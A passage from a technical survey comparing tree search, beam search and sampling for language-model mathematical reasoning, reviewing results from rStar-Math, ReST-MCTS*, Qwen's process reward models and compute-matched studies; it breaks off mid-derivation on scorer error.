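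In each round, the group built ten search trees per problem and took up to four correct and four incorrect solutions from them. They trained the policy on the correct solutions, and the value model on the tree's estimates for the steps in both correct and incorrect ones. They then used the improved models for the next round of searches. After three rounds, the model solved 53.6% of the MATH problems without search, compared with 33.2% for the original model with two examples in its prompt. The group stopped there because the gains between rounds had become small, whereas AlphaZero kept improving over a very long run of self-play.

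The trained value model also helped at answer time:

| Way of answering | MATH accuracy | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no search | 53.6% | 1.6 |
| Majority vote over 5 answers | 61.8% | 2.9 |
| Beam search, keeping 1 partial solution | 62.8% | 3.1 |
| Beam search, keeping 3 partial solutions | 66.3% | 2.3 |
| MCTS, 40 simulations | 64.0% | 10.1 |

Beam search with three partial solutions was more accurate than MCTS and about four times as fast. MCTS did slightly better only on a set of university course problems, 33.8% against 33.1%. So the value model helped, but the visit counts and repeated returns to earlier branches added little. The main results do not include a model trained on correct solutions from ordinary sampling, so they don't show how much of the improvement in training came from the trees.

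In *ReST-MCTS\**, Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), from Tsinghua University and the California Institute of Technology, did include that comparison. They trained a model to score partial solutions by their progress, from 0 at the start to 1 at a correct answer. In a three-step solution, each correct step adds 1/3. If the first step is right and the second wrong, the score falls from 1/3 to 1/9. They derived the training scores from known final answers and the search trees, so nobody had to label the steps by hand.

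The group used the search to collect solutions, trained the policy and the scoring model on them, and repeated the process. It compared this with ReST-EM, which samples ordinary chains of thought and trains on those that reach the right answer. The scores on MATH were:

| Model | Before training | Tree search, round 1 | Tree search, round 2 | Sampling, round 1 | Sampling, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
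| Llama 3, 8B | 20.8% | 31.4% | 34.3% | 30.8% | 33.5% |
| Mistral, 7B | 29.3% | 31.1% | 24.4% | 23.8% | 23.9% |
| SciGLM, 6B | 25.2% | 24.9% | 23.9% | 22.7% | 25.9% |

With Llama, tree search beat sampling by less than one percentage point in each round. Most of the apparent gain in the first round may also not reflect much new ability, because the untrained model already scored 30.0% with a few examples in its prompt. Mistral gained a little and then lost much more, and SciGLM got worse in both rounds. With tree search, all three models did improve in both rounds on the average of MATH, GPQA Diamond and C-Eval Hard, a set of difficult Chinese exam questions in mathematics and science. But on MATH, the results give little support to the idea that a model can keep improving by learning from its own searches.

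The gain from search was clearer at answer time. After further training of the scoring model, search solved 48.5% of MATH problems, compared with 42.5% for majority voting with the same number of tokens.

### rStar-Math

Microsoft's rStar project had the most impressive results. *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers* (2024) describes the original rStar, which ran MCTS with 32 rollouts per problem without training the policy. A second small model helped to choose among the solutions. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters reached 63.9% on grade-school problems this way, compared with 27.2% when a majority vote chose among solutions from the same kind of search. The method of choosing mattered far less for the strongest small model in the test, which reached 90.7% with rStar's method and 90.4% with a majority vote.

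In January 2025 Microsoft's researchers followed this with rStar-Math, a full training loop. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), they started with 747,000 mathematics problems and produced millions of solutions over four rounds of searching and retraining. The final system, with a 7-billion-parameter policy, solved 90.0% of MATH problems and 53.3% of AIME problems, more than o1-preview on both. It used search at answer time to get these scores.

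Each step in rStar-Math has two parts, an explanation in words and a piece of Python code that carries it out. If the code doesn't run, the search discards the step. DeepSeek describes no such check in its own trial, where the search relied on the value model to recognise bad steps. The check misses code that runs but computes the wrong thing, such as a triangle's area without the division by two. But it removes many faulty steps with little computation, and running the code prevents arithmetic mistakes.

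The step scorer also had an easier task than DeepSeek's value model. A search estimates how good a step is from the share of rollouts through it that succeed. This estimate is noisy, and a scorer that learns it exactly will learn the noise too. For example, if a step's true success rate is 0.5, an estimate from eight independent rollouts has a standard error of about 0.18, so it could easily come out at 0.3 or 0.7.

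Microsoft's researchers instead trained their scorer on preferences. They took steps with very high and very low estimates and trained it to give the better step y⁺ a higher score than the worse step y⁻, by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big)$$

where r is the scorer's output and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. If one step succeeded in seven of eight rollouts and another in one of eight, the first is almost certainly better, even though neither estimate is precise.

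The loop may have worked because the conditions were favourable. In the first round, the search used a DeepSeek programming model with 236 billion parameters, so the small policy began by learning from a much larger one. The problems had definite answers and fairly short solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model also had a lot of room to improve, which made it easy for a search to find better solutions than the policy wrote alone. DeepSeek, by contrast, wanted a method for general reasoning that would keep working at scale. rStar-Math shows that the loop can work under these conditions, but not which of them were necessary.

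Within weeks, plain chains of thought matched rStar-Math's performance. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released a 7-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen family, fine-tuned on R1's answers. It scored 55.5% on the 2024 AIME with a single chain of thought and no search. Because it had learned from a far larger model, the comparison doesn't show that rStar-Math's training method was worse. But there was now little reason to run a slow search with a small model just to reach that level.

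Microsoft's next system in the series, rStar2-Agent, appeared in August 2025 and kept the Python code but dropped tree search. Microsoft used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter model to write a single chain of thought, running code and reading the results along the way, with a reward only for the final answer. It scored 80.6% on the 2024 AIME. The new model was twice as large and its training differed in many ways, so again there is no direct comparison of the two methods.

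### What Qwen learned about step scores

The Qwen team's experience with process reward models matches part of DeepSeek's account and explains it better. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) first labelled steps using Monte Carlo estimation, the usual automatic method. They collected about 500,000 problems with known answers and had models write six to eight solutions to each. A model then completed the solution eight times from every step, and they labelled a step correct if at least one of its completions reached the right answer.

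These labels can be wrong in both directions. On a hard problem, a model might succeed only 5% of the time after a good step. The chance that all eight completions fail is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so the good step will usually be labelled incorrect. If a model recovers from a certain mistake 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of the eight completions succeeds is about 57%, so the mistake will be labelled correct more often than not.

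The team trained scorers on labels from three sources and gave them two tests. In one, the scorer chose the best of eight answers. In the other, ProcessBench, it had to find the first mistake in a solution or recognise that there was none:

| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Best of 8, average accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
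| Judgements by a language model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Judgements by people | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Of the three scorers, the one trained on human labels was by far the best at finding errors, with less than a third of the data. The ranking reversed when the scorers chose among finished answers, and all three did slightly worse than a simple majority vote, which averaged 66.2%.

The reversal happens because models often reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. A scorer that gives the faulty step a low score may reject the correct answer and lose a point on the best-of-eight test that it would have gained by missing the fault. The team also found that several published PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. These PRMs were mostly scoring the answer, as an outcome reward model does. A developer who tests a PRM only by how well it picks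 answers could easily miss this.

To solve this, the team kept only the examples for which Monte Carlo estimation and a language model agreed on where the error was, about 40% of the data. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on these examples scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% on the best-of-eight test, 1.4 percentage points better than the vote. The 72-billion-parameter version reached 69.3% on the best-of-eight test, but an outcome reward model of the same size reached 68.9%, so scoring each step helped very little in choosing a finished answer. The larger PRM was far better than the outcome model at finding mistakes, scoring 78.3 against 38.9, though o1-mini, which had no special training for the task, scored 87.9 when asked to act as judge.

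This supports DeepSeek's point that automatic step labels are poor, but it is less relevant to tree search. Zhang and colleagues point out that Monte Carlo estimation measures the chance of success, not whether a step is correct. Tree search needs an estimate of which branch is likely to succeed, so this is the right kind of label for a value model, though a noisy one. The main experiments did not use the scorers in a tree search or as rewards in reinforcement learning, so they don't show how well the scorers would have worked in either role.

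### Denny Zhou's case against search

Denny Zhou, who founded the reasoning team at Google Brain, takes a stronger position than DeepSeek. In lectures he has argued that a language model can reason in a human-like way by predicting token by token, without the explicit search of classical AI. On this view, a developer should train the model to write better chains of thought instead of building a search program around it.

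Zhou helped to prove a theorem that supports part of this argument. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, does only a limited number of operations in sequence for each token. But a suitable transformer of fixed depth can carry out much longer computations if it can write enough intermediate tokens. In principle, these include a tree search written out as text. So a sufficiently long chain of thought could solve any general class of problems that a search program could.

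The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce such a model, or that the model will need less compute than a program that stores the branches itself. In Go, a large enough network could in principle pick the best move without looking ahead, but AlphaGo's developers still got much stronger play by adding a search. Kimi k1.5 and R1 are better evidence for Zhou's view than the theorem is, because they show how far training on chains of thought had got by January 2025.

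### Failures and successes that nobody publishes

Published papers probably make tree search look better than it is, because they seldom mention failed attempts. A research group can publish a gain on a single benchmark, but has little to publish if its search did no better than majority voting. The group also chooses the baseline, which can change how large the gain looks. In ReST-MCTS\*, for example, a Llama model gained almost 14 percentage points over its untrained score after two rounds of training, but less than one point over training on ordinary samples.

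A company would want to keep secret a tree search that greatly improved its commercial model, but it loses much less by describing a method it has abandoned. In November 2024, Huang and colleagues complained that many institutions were obscuring how they had matched o1, and suspected that undisclosed distillation was widespread. If developers are hiding distillation, they could also be hiding the use of tree search to make training data.

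After DeepSeek's report in January 2025, fewer groups had reason to run the expensive experiment themselves. *TreeRL* (2025) says that step scorers built from tree search contribute almost nothing to reinforcement learning, but it cites DeepSeek for this, so both papers' claims rest on the same trial.

*TreeRL* used tree search despite the warning. It builds new trees with the current model throughout reinforcement learning and rewards each step by comparing it with the previous one, which avoids a separate scorer trained on old data. *DeepSearch* (2025) also uses MCTS during training, on the grounds that independent attempts keep returning to the same likely ideas and seldom reach unusual solutions. When its search finds no correct solution, it trains on the wrong attempt in which the model was most confident, so that the model can unlearn the mistake. Both papers changed the part of the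 training loop that DeepSeek had found hardest to scale.

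## What do controlled comparisons show?

Several groups have compared tree search with simpler methods while holding the model and the amount of compute roughly fixed. Usually, a simple search guided by a scoring model beats independent sampling at small compute budgets but loses its lead as the budget grows. Full MCTS has done worse, losing to sampling at every budget tested in a 2024 experiment. A few search methods have stayed ahead at larger budgets, including one tested on reasoning models. Results conflict on whether search helps more on hard problems or on easy ones.

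### What counts as an equal budget?

A tree search may generate fifty times as much text as a single chain of thought. If it solves more problems, the extra text alone could explain the improvement, so a fair comparison would be with something like a majority vote over fifty answers. Even this only roughly equalizes the computation, because a search also generates unfinished branches and repeatedly calls a scoring model.

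In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues propose that researchers report the cost of answering a question as approximately

$$C \approx 2P_{\text{policy}}T_{\text{policy}} + 2P_{\text{eval}}T_{\text{eval}} + C_{\text{verify}}$$

P is the number of parameters in the policy or the scoring model, T is the number of tokens the model processes, and the last term covers checks such as running code. The factor of two counts one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token.

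Suppose a policy with 7 billion parameters writes an answer of 240 tokens, which takes about 3.4 trillion operations. If a scoring model with 34 billion parameters then reads the answer, that takes another 16.3 trillion, so a scored answer requires nearly six times as many operations as an unscored one. Leaving the scorer's operations out of the count may do little harm when comparing tree search with best-of-N, since both need a scorer. But a majority vote needs no scorer, so it could use about 187 unscored answers for the same computation as 32 scored ones.

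Two methods that use the same number of operations can also take different amounts of time. A model can generate independent answers in parallel without interruption, but a search has to pause for scores to determine which branch to extend. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) criticises existing work for optimising computation rather than the performance of the whole system.

A good comparison also covers a range of compute budgets, because voting eventually stops improving. *Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proved that as the number of samples grows, a majority vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to give. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

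A weighted vote, which adds up the scores of matching answers instead of counting them, can sometimes fix this. If the scorer gives the right answer 0.6 on average and the wrong one 0.4, the totals are proportional to 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14, so the right answer wins. Accuracy still approaches a limit set by the policy and the scorer. Tree search can in principle exceed that limit because it changes which answers the model finishes writing.

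### Beam search and lookahead search

The best-known comparison is in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), from UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind. They tested PaLM 2-S\*, a Google language model, on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, with budgets of up to 256 sampled answers per problem. These budgets didn't include the compute used by the scorer.

They first trained the scorer on OpenAI's human step labels, but even best-of-N easily found answers that it overrated. They suspected that labels for GPT-4's solutions didn't carry over to PaLM's. So they trained a scorer on rollouts from their own model, which makes the scorer a value model in the strict sense, though they call it a PRM.

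The baseline was a weighted vote over independent answers, which is a stronger baseline than plain best-of-N. With a budget of 16, beam search generated 16 first steps, kept the best four, generated four continuations of each, and repeated this until the solutions were complete. A weighted vote then chose among the results.

Lookahead search rated each step by simulation. The model continued for up to k further steps, and the search used the scorer's rating of the point it reached. Each partial solution counted as k + 1 answers, so with k at 3, a budget of 256 answers allowed only 64 partial solutions.

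Beam search was well ahead of the baseline at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up behind. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget. Snell and colleagues regard it as representative of how MCTS would work at answer time, with the random exploration removed because the scorer is already trained. That is debatable, because lookahead search, like beam search, never returns to a branch it has dropped. Its poor results show that simulating ahead wasn't worth the extra computation here, but they are weaker evidence about MCTS as a whole.

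The results differed greatly between problems, which the averages don't show. The researchers sorted the problems into five groups by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. In the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew. In the third and fourth groups, it consistently beat the baseline. No method made much progress on the hardest group.

Choosing the best search method for each group nearly matched the baseline's accuracy with as few as a quarter of the answers, for example 16 instead of 64. This count excludes the 2,048 answers used to judge how hard each problem was. The researchers acknowledge this, and a practical system would need a way to estimate difficulty with much less computation.

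They also tried using the computing budget for revision, training a version of the model to read its previous answers and write a better one. A sequence of revisions narrowly beat the same number of independent answers. However, the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision, so they still needed a vote or a scorer to choose among them. Revision alone worked best on easy problems, while harder ones needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. This was an early sign that a model could use extra computation well by building on its own text, as reasoning models later did within a single chain of thought.

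### MCTS against sampling and REBASE

Wu and colleagues tested MCTS itself. They generated solutions with Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llemma, an open model specialised in mathematics, all fine-tuned on worked solutions. A 34-billion-parameter Llemma model scored the steps. They measured the compute budget in operations and compared the methods on 500 MATH problems and on grade-school problems.

On MATH, MCTS was less accurate than sampling at every compute budget. The group attributes this to MCTS's compute-heavy rollouts, many of which only estimate values, and to its many unfinished solutions, which leave fewer answers to vote on. They left MCTS out of the tests on grade-school problems because it gave so little accuracy for the compute it used.

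Their own method, REBASE (reward balanced search), did much better. It scores all partial solutions of the same length, measured in steps, and divides the next round of samples among them. Partial solution j receives

$$W_j = \text{Round}\left(B\,\frac{e^{R_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/T}}\right)$$

continuations, where R is its score, B is the number of samples available and T controls how strongly the search favours high scores. With eight samples, T at 0.3 and three partial solutions scoring 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, they receive five, two and one. Beam search might have dropped the weakest, but here it keeps one chance. REBASE does no rollouts and never goes back to an earlier step, so it is a tree search but not MCTS.

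The results on MATH, with a weighted vote at the end in every case, were:

| Model | Independent answers | REBASE, 32 answers | Reduction in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 42.8% (256 answers) | 45.0% | 6.4 times |
| Llemma 7B | 45.5% (256 answers) | 46.8% | 6.8 times |
| Llemma 34B | 46.7% (64 answers) | 49.2% | 1.7 times |

REBASE solved only about 6 to 13 more problems out of 500, but its policy used far less computation. The published totals seem to leave out the scorer's computation, because in them one answer from the larger Llemma model takes 4.8 times as much computation as one from the smaller, almost exactly the ratio of their sizes. Including the same large scorer for both would have made the ratio about 1.7.

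This omission doesn't undermine the comparison in the table, because the weighted vote also needs the scorer, but it matters when REBASE is compared with a plain majority vote. If the scorer reads every token once, generating and scoring 32 REBASE answers from Mistral takes about as much compute as generating 234 unscored ones. REBASE would probably still be more accurate, since weighted voting consistently beat majority voting in these experiments, but hardly any of the sixfold saving in compute would remain.

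### Does search help more on hard problems?

Later work found that beam search's advantage also shrinks with more samples in other settings. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared repeated sampling with searches guided by two kinds of scorer, one trained on final outcomes and one on individual steps. Both searches did better than repeated sampling with few samples, but their advantage had eroded by 16 samples. Letting the search generate more candidates at each step didn't help, and sometimes made it less accurate. The same problems appeared across all the benchmarks and models tested.

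These flaws were worse on hard problems and on problems unlike the scorer's training data. This conflicts with Snell and colleagues, who saw the clearest benefit on moderately hard problems, and with Wu and colleagues, who found REBASE and sampling about equal on MATH's two easiest levels but REBASE clearly ahead on the other three.

The results may disagree partly because the two groups defined "hard" differently. Snell's group measured difficulty by how often their own model succeeded, while Wu's used the benchmark's difficulty levels. They also used different scorers. On a harder problem, independent sampling finds the right answer less often, so good guidance can help more. But the scorer is also more likely to misjudge a step, and those mistakes have more influence on a search that relies on the scorer at every step. Search would then help on hard problems only as long as the scorer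 can still judge them.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) supports this reading, finding that the best method depends heavily on the policy, the process reward model and the difficulty of the problem. With a method chosen to suit these, a 1-billion-parameter model outscored a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH-500. Results like this show how much a small model can gain from good selection, but not that one search method would work across models and problems without such tuning.

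### Newer versions of MCTS

Poorly chosen settings can make MCTS look worse than it needs to. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) found that an AlphaZero-style search lost accuracy at large search budgets, and that changing how it chose branches removed the loss. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, fine-tuned on each task, and a value network built on the same model.

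ReSCALE replaced failed searches that had concentrated on a few branches at the expense of possibly better ones, a problem that larger budgets made worse. At the root of the search tree, it eliminates candidate steps in rounds. With eight candidates and 24 simulations, it runs one simulation on each candidate and drops the worse half, runs two on each of the remaining four and drops half again, then runs four on each of the last two. It also adds random noise to the candidates' initial ratings, so that the search doesn't always start from the steps the model rated highest.

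| Task | Method | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems | AlphaZero-style | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| Grade-school problems | ReSCALE | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| Game of 24 | AlphaZero-style | 74.4% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Game of 24 | ReSCALE | 71.6% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

On the grade-school problems, the budgets were roughly 500–2,000, 6,000–8,000 and 16,000–18,000 tokens. On the Game of 24, the largest budget was 4,000–6,000 tokens. In a separate test on the grade-school problems, removing the tournament lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7. Both searches used the same value network, so a poor scorer can't be the only reason accuracy falls with larger budgets.

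The comparison with simpler methods is less complete. Best-of-32 solved 53.4% of the grade-school problems with about 3,500 tokens and 54.1% of the Game of 24 puzzles with about 2,500. Both searches scored higher with fewer tokens, and the gap was very large on the Game of 24, as expected for a puzzle so well suited to tree search. But Ugadiarov and colleagues did not run best-of-N at the larger budgets, the largest of which would have allowed about 150 independent answers on the grade-school problems. They did not test majority voting either. The results therefore show that ReSCALE uses a large budget better than the older search, but not that it beats sampling at that budget.

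*Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) examines how searches use their tokens. It tests two published methods, DPTS and SSDP, on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, with limits of 3,000 to 10,000 generated tokens per problem. DPTS is based on MCTS, and SSDP saves tokens by merging branches with similar meanings.

On 500 MATH problems, they recorded how often each search finished at least one answer, right or wrong:

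| Model | Method | 3,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | DPTS (MCTS) | 29.4% | 52.2% | 66.2% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3B | SSDP (merging) | 68.8% | 79.4% | 84.0% | 81.8% |
| Llama 8B | DPTS (MCTS) | 26.0% | 46.6% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama 8B | SSDP (merging) | 67.4% | 76.2% | 81.8% | 82.0% |

With 3,000 tokens and the larger model, the MCTS method failed to finish a single answer on about three quarters of the problems. Judging by the totals Wu and colleagues published, Mistral 7B wrote about 240 tokens per MATH answer. Even if Llama's answers were three times as long, 3,000 tokens would be enough for four complete ones. DPTS improved steadily with more tokens, and its accuracy with the smaller model rose from 23.4% to 45.5%.

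SSDP, by contrast, used only about 2,000 tokens on average whatever the limit, because it had permanently discarded the branches it could have explored next. With the smaller model on grade-school problems, it ran out of branches on 1,308 of 1,319 problems and solved about 24%, compared with 28% for DPTS at the lowest limit.

The MCTS method's slow start differs from the usual pattern, in which search does best at small budgets. Beam search normally produces complete answers as it runs, while MCTS may use its first few thousand tokens to estimate which branches are worth exploring. Mahila and colleagues did not test independent sampling, so it is unclear whether DPTS would overtake it at 10,000 tokens.

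### PRISM-MCTS and the missing baselines

*PRISM-MCTS* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to make MCTS more efficient by sharing information between branches. It stores high-scoring and low-scoring steps in separate memories, and the policy receives a summary of both when it writes new steps. The policies were GPT-4.1 mini and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters.

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini, GPQA Diamond | GPT-4.1 mini, AIME 2025 | Qwen3, GPQA Diamond | Qwen3, AIME 2025 |
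|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 47.6% | 48.7% | 45.8% | 53.3% |
| ReST-MCTS\* | 60.6% | 20.0% | 58.1% | 20.0% |
| MCTS-RAG | 64.7% | 50.0% | 63.6% | 66.7% |
| PRISM-MCTS | 65.1% | 53.3% | 65.2% | 63.3% |

MCTS-RAG is an earlier method whose search includes document lookups as well as reasoning steps. On the 30 AIME problems, PRISM-MCTS solved one more than MCTS-RAG with GPT-4.1 mini and one fewer with Qwen3. The main advantage of PRISM-MCTS is that it explored fewer paths, for example 8.4 instead of 18.8 per question on GPQA with GPT-4.1 mini.

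The number of paths is a poor measure of computation because each path also involves scoring steps and updating the memories. The paper gives no total for tokens or operations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, may also have helped, since the main scores on a fact-checking test match those from runs in which it rated the steps and managed the memories. When a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters replaced it, the share of exact matches stayed the same, but the search with GPT-4.1 mini explored about 15 paths per question instead of 11.

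The baselines included neither majority voting nor best-of-N, so it is impossible to say how much of the gain over a single chain of thought came from the tree. Two results suggest that the tree alone contributed little in mathematics. When Cheng and colleagues ran ReST-MCTS\*, it solved only six AIME problems with either model, far fewer than a single chain of thought. Without its memories, PRISM-MCTS scored about 77% on the hardest MATH problems with GPT-4.1 mini, slightly below the 79% for a single chain of thought.

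### A positive result on reasoning models

The strongest evidence for search comes from *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Wang's group used small models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers. These models write chains of thought thousands of tokens long. DeepSeek had said that such text is hard to divide into steps and that it is hard to train a value model for it. Wang's group avoided the first problem by cutting the text into blocks of 4,096 tokens, regardless of content.

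To train the value model, they took about 50,000 mathematics problems and had four sizes of DeepSeek model write 14 chains of thought for each. They cut every chain at four random points and had the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, finish it from there. A program labelled each result correct, incorrect or unfinished. After they removed problems that no attempt had solved, 2.5 million examples remained. The value model, which also had 1.5 billion parameters, learned to predict the label from the text so far.

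This takes much less compute than Monte Carlo estimation at every step, and the value model can average out the noise in single completions across millions of examples.

During the search, the policy writes two possible next blocks for each partial answer, and the value model's scores determine which ones to keep. At larger budgets, several such searches run separately to preserve variety. A weighted vote chooses the final answer. This is beam search, not MCTS. The group tested it on four American high-school competitions with 30 problems each, the AIME and the Harvard-MIT tournament from 2024 and 2025:

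| Policy | Budget | One answer | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 256 answers | 19.4% | 39.7% | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| 7B | 128 answers | 38.2% | 50.5% | not given | 56.4% |
| 14B | 64 answers | 49.8% | 59.6% | not given | 61.0% |

With the smallest policy, search beat the majority vote by 6 percentage points. Weighting the votes with the value model accounted for 3.5 of those points, and using it to guide the search added the other 2.5, or three problems out of 120. The results for the larger policies can't be divided this way from the table. With the 14-billion-parameter policy, search led by only 1.4 points overall and scored lower than the majority vote on the 2025 AIME, 59.6% to 67.0%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the value model, trained on completions by the smallest policy, was less reliable on text from a stronger one.

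Other tests support the claim that the guidance itself helped. When the group kept the branching and the weighted vote but picked blocks at random, accuracy fell at every budget. Two published 7-billion-parameter process reward models barely improved on the majority vote, with or without search, perhaps because their developers had trained them on much shorter solutions. Blocks much shorter than 4,096 tokens did worse, so the search worked best when it made at most a few decisions per answer. Search brought no comparable benefit when the system picked the single highest-scoring answer at the end instead of taking a weighted vote.

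The paper underestimates the compute that search uses. It counts each call to the value model as processing one token, which gives an overhead of 0.024% for the smallest policy. But the value model must process the block before scoring it. For a full answer of 16,384 tokens, this takes a 1.5-billion-parameter value model about 49 trillion operations, the same as a policy of that size needs to generate the answer. Total compute therefore roughly doubles for the smallest policy and rises by about 11% for the largest.

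This makes no difference to the comparison with the weighted vote, which also requires reading every answer. The paper reports that search needs 50% to 96% fewer operations than majority voting to reach a given accuracy. If search took twice as many operations, the 50% saving would disappear and the 96% saving would fall to 92%, so search would still have a large advantage where majority voting has nearly stopped improving.

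A bigger model may still be a better use of the same computation. With search, the 14-billion-parameter policy scored 61.0%, about the same as R1's 60.8% for a single answer. But by the paper's formula, 64 full-length answers from that policy take about 24 times as many operations as one from R1, which activates 37 billion parameters per token. The small model needs far less memory, which helps anyone who can't run R1.

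### What happens after reinforcement learning?

Most of the policies in these experiments had learned by imitating worked solutions. DeepSeek's small models, for example, had learned to imitate R1's answers. Search could add less to a policy trained with reinforcement learning, because that training teaches the policy to produce on its own the kind of attempt that a search would otherwise have to find.

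Wang and colleagues tested this in an appendix. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter policy further with PPO for 2,250 steps, rewarding only correct final answers, and then applied the same search. The search still did better than the majority vote and the weighted vote. The value model had learned from the policy's behaviour before the PPO training, so its guidance remained useful after at least a moderate change in the policy.

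They also measured how often at least one of N attempts was correct. Averaged over the four competitions, the results were:

| Attempts per problem | Before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.9% | 35.0% |
| 32 | 49.7% | 50.7% |
| 256 | 63.9% | 62.2% |

As in *DeepSeekMath*, the policy answered correctly more often, but it did not solve a wider range of problems when given many attempts. A perfect scorer choosing among 256 attempts would have gained slightly more from the model before PPO. But 62.2% is far above the 45.7% that search had reached with the original policy, so better selection could still have helped considerably.

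This was a very small model with limited reinforcement learning. R1-Zero was hundreds of times larger and trained for far longer. A comparable test at that scale would need a value model that can judge much stronger reasoning. The shrinking gain on the 14-billion-parameter policy suggests that a value model trained on a small model's attempts might not be good enough.

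## Why would a method that mastered Go do badly on text?

Search raised AlphaGo's rating from about 3,000 to about 5,200. In controlled comparisons, it has mostly raised language models' scores by a few percentage points or lowered them. DeepSeek blamed the size of the search space and the difficulty of training a value model. Other researchers have proposed other causes, most of which depend on one another. For example, search would work much better on a very large tree if it could score unfinished text accurately.

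### Too many moves

A Go player has about 250 legal moves each turn, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary that may exceed 100,000. A 150-move game of Go has about 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible sequences, and a 1,000-token text, which is short for a chain of thought, has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. UCT, the standard selection rule, tries every child of a node once before it returns to any of them, so it would need 100,000 simulations before it could search beyond the first token.

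These figures exaggerate the difficulty, because nearly all of those texts are gibberish and a trained model gives them almost no probability. If the model's uncertainty at each token is equivalent, on average, to a choice between 1.5 equally likely tokens, then 1,000 tokens allow about 10¹⁷⁶ plausible texts. That is still far too many to explore, but so was the tree AlphaGo faced, and its policy network narrowed that tree in the same way. Length adds more to the difficulty than vocabulary does, since a chain of 10,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁷⁶¹ plausible texts.

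Developers usually shorten the tree by treating a sentence or a line of algebra as one move. If a step averages 40 tokens, a chain of 4,000 tokens has 100 decisions instead of 4,000, and the scorer evaluates a complete statement. However, a program can't list every possible sentence the way it can list every legal move in Go, so the search may never try a step that the policy rarely writes. A long step also gets a single score, even if its first half is right and its second half is wrong.

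In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) estimated how each step in a mathematical solution changed the model's chance of reaching the right answer. Most steps changed it little or not at all. In one example, a single step supplied the key idea, and the model always finished correctly from there. A search that branches at every step therefore uses most of its computation on choices that make little or no difference.

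A search can instead branch only where the model is unsure. In *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, Zhang and colleagues let their models use tools such as a Python interpreter. After each tool result, they opened a new node only if the model was, on average, more than twice as uncertain about the next 16 tokens as about the text before them. In samples of 256 trees, the search covered the equivalent of about four first-level branches on mathematics problems and about two on questions that required looking up facts. With trees this narrow, the size of the vocabulary can't be what limits the search.

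### Cuts that remove the right path

A narrow tree is only useful if it contains the right path. Suppose a search prunes its branches 20 times on the way to an answer, and each round of pruning has a 95% chance of keeping the right path. The chance that all 20 rounds keep it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For that chance to reach 90%, each round would have to keep the right path about 99.5% of the time.

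This may be one reason long blocks worked best for Wang and colleagues, who searched through chains of thought in blocks of 4,096 tokens. At that length, a 16,384-token answer goes through only four cuts, and a path with a 95% chance of surviving each cut has about an 81% chance of surviving all four.

The calculation assumes that only one path leads to the answer and that errors at different cuts are independent. Mathematical problems often have several solutions. If three paths were right, each with an independent 36% chance of surviving, at least one would survive 74% of the time. Errors at different cuts may also be related, because a scorer that underrates one kind of argument will probably underrate every step of it. The right path then tends either to survive every cut or to be discarded early. This raises its average chance of surviving above 36%, but running the search again won't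 help with the problems where it was discarded.

MCTS has some protection against discarding a good branch, because its exploration bonus eventually brings the search back to branches that have scored badly. But this can take a long time. Suppose a node has two children and the constant c in UCT is 0.5. One child keeps an average value of 0.6, while the other, which is the right one, fails every time the search tries it. After the first failure, the search returns to the right child when the parent has had 15 visits, then at 69 visits, and then at about 240. With a budget of 100 simulations, that child gets only three attempts. On a hard problem, where even a good step leads to success only occasionally, this effectively prunes the branch.

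### Scores that are partly error

Any search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate tends to keep candidates that the scorer has overrated. The size of this effect is easy to calculate if quality and error are both normally distributed.

Let q be a candidate's true quality, measured from the average, with standard deviation σ_q. The scorer reports s = q + e, where e is an independent error with standard deviation σ_e. Given a score, the best estimate of the quality behind it is

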